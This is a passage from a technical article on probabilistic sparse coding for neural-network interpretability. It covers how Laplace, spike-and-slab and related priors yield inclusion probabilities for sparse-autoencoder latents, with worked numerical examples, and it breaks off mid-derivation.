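# Probabilistic sparse coding for interpretability: spike-and-slab priors, Laplace priors and the uncertainty over which features are active

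## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the claim that a feature is active

Sparse coding describes a signal as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large collection called a dictionary. The signal can be a patch of a photograph, a stretch of sound, or the internal state of a neural network. For any one signal, nearly all the weights are zero, and the few nonzero weights give a short description of what the signal contains. Most sparse coding algorithms return a single description. Probabilistic sparse coding, which grew out of neuroscience, statistics and signal processing, returns a distribution over descriptions, which gives the probability that each dictionary vector is in use.

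Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks represent and compute, began using sparse coding on a large scale in 2023, mostly in its non-probabilistic form. Their tools list the "active features" for each word of a text, and people read the list as an account of what the language model represents at that point. The tools usually don't report how uncertain each entry is. Whether adding probabilities would make these readings more trustworthy depends on how the tools produce the list and what errors they make.

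### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, that list has 1,024 entries. Each entry, or neuron, rarely stands for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

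The usual explanation is that networks represent properties of the input as directions in the space of activation vectors, and that these directions need not line up with neurons. A property represented this way is called a feature. The activation vector for a token in a French legal document contains some of the French direction plus some of the legal direction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this addition with images. The sum of a vision network's activation vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball was close to its vector for an image showing both.

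An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks exploit this. They trained toy networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Sparsity limits this interference because overlapping features are seldom active together.

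It is less certain how well the picture fits large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than single directions.

### The linear model

Written as an equation, the picture is

x = Dz + noise

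Here x is the activation vector (after subtracting a constant offset), D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column per dictionary vector, and z is a list of coefficients, one per column and nearly all zero. The noise term is the part of x that the weighted sum of dictionary vectors leaves out. The set of nonzero coefficients is the support. Researchers have to learn D from data because nobody knows a language model's true features. The learned unit attached to a column of D is called a latent, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.

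D has more columns than rows, so infinitely many choices of z reproduce the same x. The problem can be solved only by assuming that z is sparse, and even that assumption is not always enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A simple decoder recovers a single active feature exactly. When all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and x is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

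### From image patches to language models

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs from only a few vectors at a time. The vectors they found looked like short, oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the early visual cortex respond to. By 2012, when Bengio, Courville and Vincent published their review *Representation Learning*, engineers were also using sparse codes for images, audio and text.

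Klindt and colleagues trace the history from there to language models. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues computed sparse codes for word vectors, and precision on a test of whether people could interpret the dimensions rose from 46% to 92%. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the language model BERT in 2021. Two groups then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn the dictionary together with a fast way to compute the code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presented theirs as a solution to Olshausen and Field's dictionary learning problem. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,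 trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Bricken and colleagues first tried several classical sparse coding methods, which search for the best z separately for every x. They preferred an autoencoder because it scales better and because they worried that a stronger solver might use the activations to recover features that the language model itself cannot access. If that worry is right, more exact inference is not necessarily more faithful to the model, and this concern applies to Bayesian methods as much as to classical ones.

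### What an encoder returns

The decoder of an SAE is the linear model above. The encoder computes z from x in a single pass. It calculates a score for each latent as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, then applies a rule that sets most of the scores to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that Dz comes close to x. The main encoder types differ in the rule they apply to the scores.

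The ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Since this would let through many small values, training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the outputs (the L1 penalty). An output of 0.4 means that the decoder adds 0.4 times a dictionary vector, not that the feature has a 40% chance of being active. The size of the output is also partly a convention. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, unless the length of the dictionary vectors is fixed, shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to match changes the outputs but not the reconstructions.

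The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active latents, k. It keeps the k highest scores, again as activation amounts, and zeroes the rest. They found evidence of fewer spurious activations than with ReLU. Simple token patterns accounted for more than 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations, at slightly lower precision. But k is the same for every token, so whether a latent stays active depends on how its score ranks among the others. The encoder can therefore zero a latent with good evidence when a token contains many features, and keep one with poor evidence when it contains few.

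The JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own threshold, θ. Scores below θ become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had in mind a latent whose score is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false positives, and shifting all scores down to block them would understate the true ones. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active latent, so θ settles where activating a latent right at the threshold reduces the error by λ on average. The threshold therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ, and it need not match, for example, the score at which the feature becomes more likely present than absent.

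### Posterior, inclusion probability, calibration

A Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, which describes how often each latent is active, and how strongly, before x is taken into account. The likelihood is how probable the observed x would be if a particular set of latents were active. In the linear model, it depends on how much noise is needed to account for the difference between x and the reconstruction from those latents. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every candidate support, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior probability of each support given x.

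Suppose a dictionary has two latents, one for legal language and one for bureaucratic language, whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other. The activation vector for a particular token lies between the two directions, somewhat nearer the legal one. The following calculation uses invented likelihoods.

| Active latents | Prior | Likelihood (relative) | Product | Posterior |
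|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Legal only | 0.0099 | 0.6 | 0.00594 | 0.66 |
| Bureaucratic only | 0.0099 | 0.3 | 0.00297 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.01 |

"Both" fits the data best and still ends up improbable, because the prior makes it so rare. The inclusion probability of a latent is the total posterior probability of all supports that contain it, or P(zᵢ ≠ 0 | x). For the legal latent it is 0.66 + 0.01 = 0.67, and for the bureaucratic one 0.34. (This only makes sense if the prior gives an exact zero some probability of its own, which not every sparse prior does.)

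Evidence for one latent lowers the probability of the other. If other evidence established that the bureaucratic latent is active, only two rows of the table would remain, and the probability of the legal one would drop from 0.67 to 0.01/0.34, or about 0.03. Statisticians call this explaining away. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone on holiday hears that their burglar alarm has gone off and fears a burglary, then learns of a small earthquake nearby and relaxes. The two causes are independent until we know that the alarm went off. A list of inclusion probabilities does not record this dependence. The full posterior does, but it has a row for every possible support, and m latents have 2ᵐ of them.

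Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. When a method assigns a latent a 0.9 probability of being active, the latent should be active in about 90% of those cases. An exact posterior is calibrated on average if the data come from the assumed model with the assumed prior, dictionary and noise. With a wrong prior or a nonlinear network, this is no longer guaranteed. Calibration is also not enough, since a method that assigned 0.01 to both latents on every token would be perfectly calibrated in the example above but useless. Even so, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count calibration tests among the stronger kinds of evidence when someone uses a feature for prediction or diagnosis. Such a test requires knowing when a latent should be active, which is hard to determine in a language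 model.

### Two ways to be wrong

Interpretability work repeatedly makes claims of the form "feature i is active on this token". Such a claim rests on a nonzero output from latent i and on a label that a person or, often, another language model has given the latent after examining texts that activate it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the latent's value from the concept, and call a latent interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The claim can fail as a false presence, when the latent is on but the feature is absent, or as a missed presence, when the feature is present but the latent is off.

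Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, so about one activation in five is a false presence. That rate varies widely with the strength of activation. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic where the latent is barely active, compared with 98% where its activation exceeds 5. These figures are close to a calibration curve for one latent, and they show that recording it only as "active" loses information about reliability. Bricken and colleagues could measure this only because the character set determines which tokens are Arabic. They note that most of their features, such as one for text about fantasy games, allow no such simple check.

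The same latent also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in a random sample of text. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps systematically. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that did activate the latent, so bad test texts do not explain the result. The 6% share is modest, but the researchers had to exclude most latents from the test, including the rare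 ones, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider.

Some of these misses would remain even with a perfect posterior. Wherever the Arabic latent did not fire on "al-", a second latent specific to Arabic script fired instead. Training had split the concept between two dictionary vectors, so a correct calculation would give the first a low probability of being active there. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against equating an inactive latent with absent information. They treat encoder errors as a separate problem, and those are the errors that a probability could help with.

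Active latents that score close to the cutoff are the clearest candidates for doubt. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared TopK latents in GPT-2 on texts and their paraphrases. Under paraphrase, 94.1% of the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A list of active latents doesn't distinguish the two groups. Some of the dropouts are legitimate, since a paraphrase can remove a word that a latent tracks. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered rare latents' chance of surviving a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent listed as active is reliable.

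A point estimate gives a single code without the probability of either kind of error. In the legal and bureaucratic example, the most probable support is "legal only", but reporting it carries a 0.33 probability of a false presence and a 0.34 probability of a missed one. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two features share a single dimension and push in opposite directions with equal strength. A ReLU decoder assigns a positive value to the first feature and a negative value to the second. When both are active they cancel, and the decoder returns two zeros, as it does when neither is active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the posterior probability that both are active given two zeros is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or about 1% for p = 0.1 and 16% for p = 0.3.

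## Choosing a prior for sparse activations

Computing inclusion probabilities requires a prior, and SAE training already uses one, though few papers state it. The penalty that makes codes sparse is the negative logarithm of a prior, up to a constant. The L1 penalty corresponds to a prior that assigns zero probability to a latent being exactly off.

### The Laplace prior and its mode

Consider one latent whose dictionary vector has length one. Multiplying the activation vector x entry by entry with that dictionary vector and adding up the results gives a score, y. If no other latent contributes to the score, then y = z + noise, where z is the latent's coefficient and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The Laplace prior gives z the density

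p(z) = (b/2) e^(−b|z|)

This has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, faster for larger b. The likelihood is proportional to e^(−(y − z)²/2σ²). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives

(y − z)²/2σ² + b|z| + constant

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty. The same steps for a whole dictionary give ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² + bΣ|zᵢ|. The code that minimises the L1-penalised error is therefore the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable code given x under a Laplace prior. Statisticians call the regression version of this estimate the LASSO.

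For positive z, the derivative is zero at z = y − bσ². If y is smaller than bσ², no positive solution exists, and the minimum is at zero. Negative scores behave symmetrically. This rule, called soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by bσ² and zeroes any score that would cross it. If z cannot be negative, the rule becomes max(y − bσ², 0), which is a ReLU applied to y − bσ².

The exact zeros come from reporting only the peak of the posterior, the MAP estimate. The Laplace prior is continuous, so it gives z = 0 a probability of zero, and no observation can change that. Every latent therefore has an inclusion probability of 1 on every token. With b = σ = 1 and a score of y = 0, the MAP estimate is zero, but the posterior probability that |z| exceeds 0.5 is 42%. If a latent counts as active only when |z| exceeds some small cutoff, the answer depends on the cutoff. Lowering it from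 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability from 42% to 86%.

In *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011) distinguish weak sparsity, where most values are close to zero but none is exactly zero, from strong sparsity, which requires exact zeros. On several data sets, they found that models with strongly sparse priors predicted unseen data better than L1 minimisation, even when computing time was limited.

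The Laplace posterior's second problem is that it can lie much farther from the truth than its own mode, the LASSO estimate. *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) proves this for the case where each of n coefficients has its own measurement with noise of standard deviation 1, which corresponds to a dictionary of perpendicular vectors. If b is about √(2 log n), the usual choice, the LASSO is close to the best possible estimator, with a squared error of order s log n when s coefficients are nonzero. But if all true coefficients are zero and b grows more slowly than √n, the posterior probability of lying within a distance of order √n × min(1/b, 1) of the truth tends to zero as n grows. For the usual b, that distance is of order √(n/log n), far more than the LASSO's error unless a large share of the coefficients is nonzero.

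With a million coefficients, all truly zero, and b = 5.26, the LASSO returns a vector of exact zeros about 86% of the time, but a typical draw from the posterior lies more than 200 units from that vector. The draw is off by only about a quarter of the noise level on each coefficient, but these errors accumulate over a million coefficients. Castillo and colleagues explain that the requirements on b conflict, because it must be large to push absent coefficients to zero and moderate to allow for the present ones. The theorem doesn't cover overlapping dictionary vectors, and it concerns the total error rather than the error on any one latent. For interpretability, the more basic defect is that posterior draws contain no exact zeros.

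### The spike-and-slab prior

A spike-and-slab prior models whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is when active. Each latent is active with probability π, the prior rate, and its coefficient is then drawn from a spread-out distribution (the slab). Otherwise, the coefficient is exactly zero (the spike).

Let the slab be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the latent is off, the score consists only of noise and has variance σ². If it is on, the score is the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities and has variance σ² + τ². Bayes' rule compares how well these two distributions predict the observed score. As a logarithm of the odds that the latent is on,

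log-odds = ln(π/(1 − π)) + ½ ln(σ²/(σ² + τ²)) + (y²/2)(1/σ² − 1/(σ² + τ²))

The first term is the prior odds. The second is a fixed penalty on the slab, which spreads its probability over a wide range of scores and so assigns less to any particular small score. The third is the evidence from the score, which grows with the square of the score. The inclusion probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

With a prior rate of 0.01, a noise standard deviation of 1 and a slab standard deviation of 3, the formula becomes −5.746 + 0.45y². A score of 3 gives an inclusion probability of about 0.16, a score of 4 gives 0.81 and a score of 5 gives 0.996. The probability passes one half at y = 3.57. A score of 2, which would be significant at the 5% level in a conventional test, gives only 0.02, because latents that are off are 99 times as common as those that are on and sometimes produce such scores by chance.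 If the prior rate is 0.001, the probability at y = 4 drops from 0.81 to about 0.30.

Weak activations remain hard to find when the probabilities are exact. Even if every assumption in this example holds, only 26% of active latents get an inclusion probability above one half. The rest have scores that noise alone could easily produce. About 12% of the latents above one half are off. A calibrated method would give this error rate correctly, but removing it would require better data.

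### From penalties to encoders

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) showed that the usual SAE encoders compute only one step of proximal gradient descent, an algorithm for solving a penalised problem separately for every token. The algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error. This gives each latent a score u, the dot product of its dictionary vector with x after subtracting the offset from x. The algorithm then replaces u with the value v that minimises ½(v − u)² plus the penalty on v.

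If the penalty is L1 and v cannot be negative, the result is soft thresholding, which gives the ReLU encoder. An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the objective for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Keeping a score u then adds λ, and dropping it adds u²/2, so the algorithm keeps scores above √(2λ) unchanged and zeroes the others, as a JumpReLU encoder does. Allowing at most k nonzero coefficients, with no penalty on them, gives TopK. Zhu and colleagues then replace the dictionary in this step with a separate, trainable weight matrix and offset, which turns the step into an encoder.

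The single step gives the exact MAP code only if the dictionary vectors are perpendicular. Otherwise, it ignores their overlap, except to the extent that the trained weights compensate for it.

The L0 penalty is the closest to a spike-and-slab prior. For positive scores in the one-latent example, a JumpReLU encoder with its threshold at 3.57 switches the latent on exactly when the inclusion probability exceeds one half. But the thresholds of a trained JumpReLU encoder are not enough to recover the inclusion probabilities. With the same slab, a noise level of 1.5 and a prior rate of 0.19 also give a probability of one half at a score of 3.57, but a score of 5 then gives 0.90 rather than 0.996, and a score of 3 gives 0.34 rather than 0.16.

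The L1 objective can also come from more than one prior. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive it from a model in which each activation vector is the sum of a random number of contributions, each belonging to one latent. A latent that receives no contributions is exactly zero. The L1 penalty appears only after they let the number of contributions go to infinity while each one shrinks, and in that limit the exact zeros disappear. They then place an exponential prior on the total activation and a uniform prior on how the latents share it. Giving each latent its own exponential prior is a different choice that leads to the same objective. Priors that share a training objective can still have different posteriors, so a researcher can't use the objective alone to determine how uncertain to be.

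### Choosing the slab, or replacing the spike

The Gaussian slab is popular because its integrals have simple solutions, but its thin tails shrink large coefficients too much. With the numbers above, the expected coefficient of an active latent is 0.9y, so a score of 20 gives an estimate of 18, which is two noise standard deviations too low if the true value is 20. Banerjee, Castillo and Ghosal (2021) warn in their review *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* that this over-shrinkage can make estimates suboptimal or even inconsistent. Under a Gaussian slab centred on zero, values near zero are also the most likely for an active latent, which makes active and inactive latents harder to tell apart. Some statisticians therefore prefer slabs with almost no probability near zero.

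A Laplace slab has heavier tails than a Gaussian one and, unlike a plain Laplace prior, is paired with a spike. Castillo and colleagues obtained favourable results for this combination when the prior on the number of active coefficients penalises large numbers strongly enough. Estimating the prior rate from the data can undo this advantage. In *Empirical Bayes analysis of spike and slab posterior distributions*, Castillo and Mismer (2018) chose the rate that makes the observed scores most probable. The posterior median was then close to optimal, but for some sparse vectors the posterior as a whole was too spread out. Its squared error was at least of order s·e^√(log(n/s)), against an optimum of 2s·log(n/s). A Cauchy slab, which has much heavier tails, removed the problem. The practical difference may be small at the sizes now in use. For n/s = 20,000, the two expressions are about 23s and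 20s, though the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies the first.

SAE coefficients are usually non-negative, and a slab can enforce this. Replacing the Gaussian slab in the example with its positive half raises the inclusion probability for a score of 4 from 0.81 to 0.90, because the slab no longer assigns half its probability to negative values. For a score of −4, the inclusion probability falls from 0.81 to less than 0.001.

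Zhu and colleagues argue that requiring codes to be non-negative is often wrong for language models. If a direction represents man at one end and woman at the other, a non-negative code needs two latents to represent it. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In tests on four language models, it usually reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU encoders. With signed codes, however, an active latent can mean either of two opposite things, so the useful quantities are the separate probabilities that z is positive and that z is negative.

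Binary latents are simpler still, since an active latent always has the same value c. The log-odds become ln(π/(1 − π)) + (cy − c²/2)/σ², which is linear in y, so the inclusion probability is an ordinary sigmoid of the score. A binary prior suits features that are either present or absent. If a feature varies in strength, the model may switch on other latents to account for the variation, as when c = 3 and a score of 8 leaves 5 units unexplained.

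Another approach is to soften the spike. The spike-and-slab LASSO, which Bai, Ročková and George (2021) review in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO*, mixes two Laplace distributions, a narrow one with rate b₀ and a wide one with rate b₁. If the two rates are equal, the prior reduces to the plain Laplace, and as b₀ goes to infinity the narrow component becomes a true spike. For a coefficient of size |z|, the probability that it came from the wide component is

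1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)(b₀/b₁) e^(−|z|(b₀ − b₁)))

With b₀ = 20, b₁ = 1 and π = 0.01, this probability rises from 0.13 at |z| = 0.3 to 0.87 at |z| = 0.5. The method therefore shrinks small coefficients heavily and large ones hardly at all, and its mode still contains exact zeros. But the formula treats z as known, so evaluating it at the most probable z ignores the uncertainty about z and does not give the inclusion probability given x.

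The horseshoe prior replaces the two components with one continuous distribution. Each coefficient is Gaussian with its own random scale, drawn from the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. The resulting density is infinite at zero and has heavy tails, so it shrinks noise strongly but barely changes large coefficients. It is easier to compute with than a spike because there are no on/off variables to search over. But like the Laplace prior, it gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. Banerjee and colleagues describe substitutes for inclusion probabilities that use posterior quantiles and can work very well for deciding which coefficients matter. Those decisions still need a threshold, and the substitutes can't be checked as probabilities that z is nonzero, because under the horseshoe that probability is always 1.

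### Setting the rate, the noise and the slab width

Changing one assumption in the one-latent example at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Assumptions | y = 3 | y = 4 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior rate 0.01, noise 1, slab 3 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.996 |
| Prior rate 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Prior rate 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| Slab 100 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Noise 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.997 | above 0.999 |

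The very wide slab makes latents much harder to switch on, because it spreads probability over enormous scores that never occur. It is therefore not a cautious choice, even though it favours no particular strength. Underestimating the noise is at least as harmful. If the true noise level is 1 and the model uses 0.8, about 12 times as many absent latents get a probability above one half of being active as with the correct noise level.

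The simplest way to set the prior rate π is to fix it in advance, for example at 1/n for n coefficients. This choice is conservative. Castillo and Mismer note that the posterior median then behaves much like a rule that keeps only scores above √(2 log n), which is 5.26 for a million coefficients. Their alternative chooses the π that maximises Σ ln((1 − π)φ(yᵢ) + πg(yᵢ)), where φ is the density of a score when the latent is off and g its density when the latent is on. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average inclusion probability over all scores must equal π. Because this match holds by construction, it is not evidence that the individual probabilities are calibrated.

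A fully Bayesian method puts a prior on π. Bai and colleagues recommend a Beta(1, p) distribution for p coefficients, which favours low rates but lets the data raise them. Mohamed and colleagues give each latent its own rate, slab mean and slab variance, put priors on all three, and learn them together with the rest of the model.

Separate rates make sense for language models because some latents are active far more often than others. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. If a researcher gave such a latent a rate of 0.01, suited to a rarer one, a score of 3 would yield a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.67. SAE training uses billions of activation vectors, which is enough to estimate a rate for all but the rarest latents.

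The noise level σ is harder to interpret. In laboratory data, noise often comes from the measuring instrument, but in an SAE it is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so it changes with the size of the dictionary and may contain features that the dictionary lacks. Researchers can learn σ along with the other quantities. However, Bai and colleagues report that making the width of the Laplace components proportional to σ, which is often done for convenience, leads to severe underestimates of the noise when few coefficients are nonzero, causing the model to overfit.

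When the dictionary is also learned, a bad sparsity setting can corrupt the dictionary vectors as well as the probabilities. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes tests on artificial data with an average of 11 active features per input. SAEs that used 11 active latents recovered the true features. SAEs that used 18 learned some mixtures of features, but many of their latents were still correct. With 5, every latent was affected, because the SAE combined features that tend to occur together so that it could represent them with fewer latents. In this experiment, assuming too few active features did more harm than assuming too many. In a language model, the true number is unknown and can't be inferred from good reconstruction.

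### When features are not independent

The calculations so far assume that latents are independent under the prior. SAE penalties imply the same assumption, because a penalty summed over latents and tokens corresponds to a product of separate priors. Real features are often correlated, and these correlations can change the probabilities by a large amount.

The 1% posterior probability that the legal and bureaucratic latents are both active depends on the assumption that they occur independently. If each is still active on one token in a hundred, but the other is also active on half of those tokens, the prior probability of both rises from 0.0001 to 0.005. With the same likelihoods, the posterior probability of both rises to 50%, and the inclusion probability of the bureaucratic latent rises from 0.34 to 0.67.

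Correlation across tokens matters in the same way. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens overall, but on half of the tokens that directly follow one where it was active. In the one-latent example, a score of 3 should then give a probability of 0.95 if the latent was active on the previous token and 0.08 if it was not. A prior that treats tokens as independent gives 0.16 in both cases, so its probabilities may be wrong in nearly every passage even if they are right on average over the whole text.

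In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a context of 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector in the language models they studied. Some of this would occur by chance, since any 500 vectors explain part of another vector. They also found that activation vectors vary in more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that the number of active features grows. Standard SAE objectives correspond to a prior in which that number has the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the budget of active latents is too small for the local variation, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of latents even for activation vectors that lie close together. A change in which latents are active may then reflect the budget rather than a change in what the model represents.

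Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative from Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the new part. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as those of the best standard SAEs, with a normalised error of 0.139 against 0.152 on stories and 0.152 against 0.149 on computer code. The predictable part matched the slowly changing component of the activations much more closely than standard SAE codes did, scoring 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37. The predictable part also grouped the words correctly in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, while standard SAE codes followed the misleading first reading. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the new prior is still a simplification, because it treats the new parts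 as independent over time.

Images have the same problem in two dimensions. Vision networks divide an image into patches, and an SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its training loss. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) showed that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation vector better than equally many random patches from the same image. Standard SAEs often split an object among several latents or miss patches within it, so a latent for grass may be off on patches that plainly show grass. Under an independent prior, the latent's inclusion probability would not rise on such a patch just because all its neighbours show grass.

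Their Spatial-SAE combines a local code for edges and small objects with a smooth code that the prior encourages neighbouring patches to share. On artificial data with known features, it identified active features more accurately than a standard SAE in all 300 comparisons for TopK and in 85% of them for ReLU. The artificial features tended to spread over neighbouring patches, which favours the method, although Mencattini and colleagues did not generate the data from their own prior. In the vision network DINOv2, they found the latent that best detected each type of object or surface and scored it relative to a supervised detector. The average score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 for TopK. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail.

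Both alternatives return a single code per input, and neither set of experiments tested inclusion probabilities. These probabilities would be harder to compute than under an independent prior, because the probability that a given set of features is active on one token or patch would depend on which features are active on the others.

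## Computing which features are active in one input

Suppose the dictionary D, the prior rate π, the slab and the noise level σ are known. The remaining task is to find the probability that each latent is active for one activation vector x. When dictionary vectors overlap, computing these probabilities exactly requires a separate calculation for every possible support.

### Why the exact answer is a sum over supports

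For a Gaussian slab with standard deviation 1, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, give the posterior weight of a support S in closed form:

w(S) ∝ (π/(1 − π))^|S| × exp(½ bᵀA⁻¹b) / √(det A)

Here |S| is the number of latents in S, and D_S contains only their dictionary vectors. The vector b = D_Sᵀx/σ² holds their scores, and the matrix A = D_SᵀD_S/σ² + I holds their overlaps (I is the identity matrix). The first factor is the prior odds. The exponential is large when the support fits x well, and the determinant lowers the weight of supports that could also have fitted many other inputs. For a single latent, the formula reduces to the log-odds in the one-latent example. Dividing a support's weight by the sum of the weights over all supports gives its posterior probability.

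If the dictionary vectors were perpendicular, A would be diagonal and w(S) would split into one factor per latent, so the one-latent formula would be exact for each latent. Ray and Szabó (2019), in *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional linear regression with sparse priors*, note that fast exact algorithms are usually restricted to this case. In superposition the vectors overlap, so w(S) no longer splits this way. K latents have 2^K supports, so a laptop can enumerate the roughly one million supports of 20 latents, but 100 latents have about 10³⁰, which is too many to enumerate.

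Sparsity reduces the number of supports to sum over, but still leaves too many. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, 733 billion triples and about 10⁹⁹ supports of size 32, and the sum has to be repeated for every token. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke, 2012) keeps only the supports in regions of high probability and calculates the integrals over the coefficients exactly. Its accuracy depends on which supports are kept, since any support left out gets a probability of zero.

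A spike-and-slab posterior typically has several separate peaks, whose number grows exponentially with the number of latents, whereas a Laplace prior gives a posterior with only one peak. This difference explains most of the problems with approximate methods.

### Two overlapping latents, worked exactly

In a small example, two latents are each off or on at strength 1. Their dictionary vectors d₁ and d₂ have length 3 and cosine similarity 0.9, so each has squared length 9 and their dot product is 8.1. The noise has standard deviation 1, and each latent has a prior probability of 0.05 of being on. The input is the midpoint of the two vectors, x = (d₁ + d₂)/2.

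The relative likelihood of a support is e^(−distance²/2), where distance is measured between x and the support's reconstruction. With neither latent active, the squared distance is (9 + 9 + 16.2)/4 = 8.55. With one active, it is (9 + 9 − 16.2)/4 = 0.45. With both active, the reconstruction is 2x, which is as far from x as zero is, so the squared distance is again 8.55.

| Active latents | Squared distance | Likelihood (relative) | Prior | Product | Posterior |
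|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.55 | 0.0139 | 0.9025 | 0.01256 | 0.142 |
| First only | 0.45 | 0.7985 | 0.0475 | 0.03793 | 0.429 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.7985 | 0.0475 | 0.03793 | 0.429 |
| Both | 8.55 | 0.0139 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

Each latent has an inclusion probability of 0.43, and the probability that at least one is active is 0.86. In other words, one of the two is probably there, but the input gives no indication which. A tool that lists every latent above one half would list neither. (Geneticists, who often face such ties, report the pair together as a credible set.)

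Whether one latent is on depends strongly on whether the other is, an extreme case of explaining away. If the second latent is off, the first is on with probability 0.429/(0.142 + 0.429) = 0.75. If the second is on, this drops to 0.0004/0.43, or about 0.0009.

The same example shows why a fixed weighted sum of the entries of x can't give the exact probability. Let h₁ = d₁·x − 7.44, the log-odds of the first latent when the second is off, and define h₂ in the same way. Adding up the four supports gives the exact log-odds of the first latent:

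h₁ − ln(1 + e^h₂) + ln(1 + e^(h₂ − 8.1))

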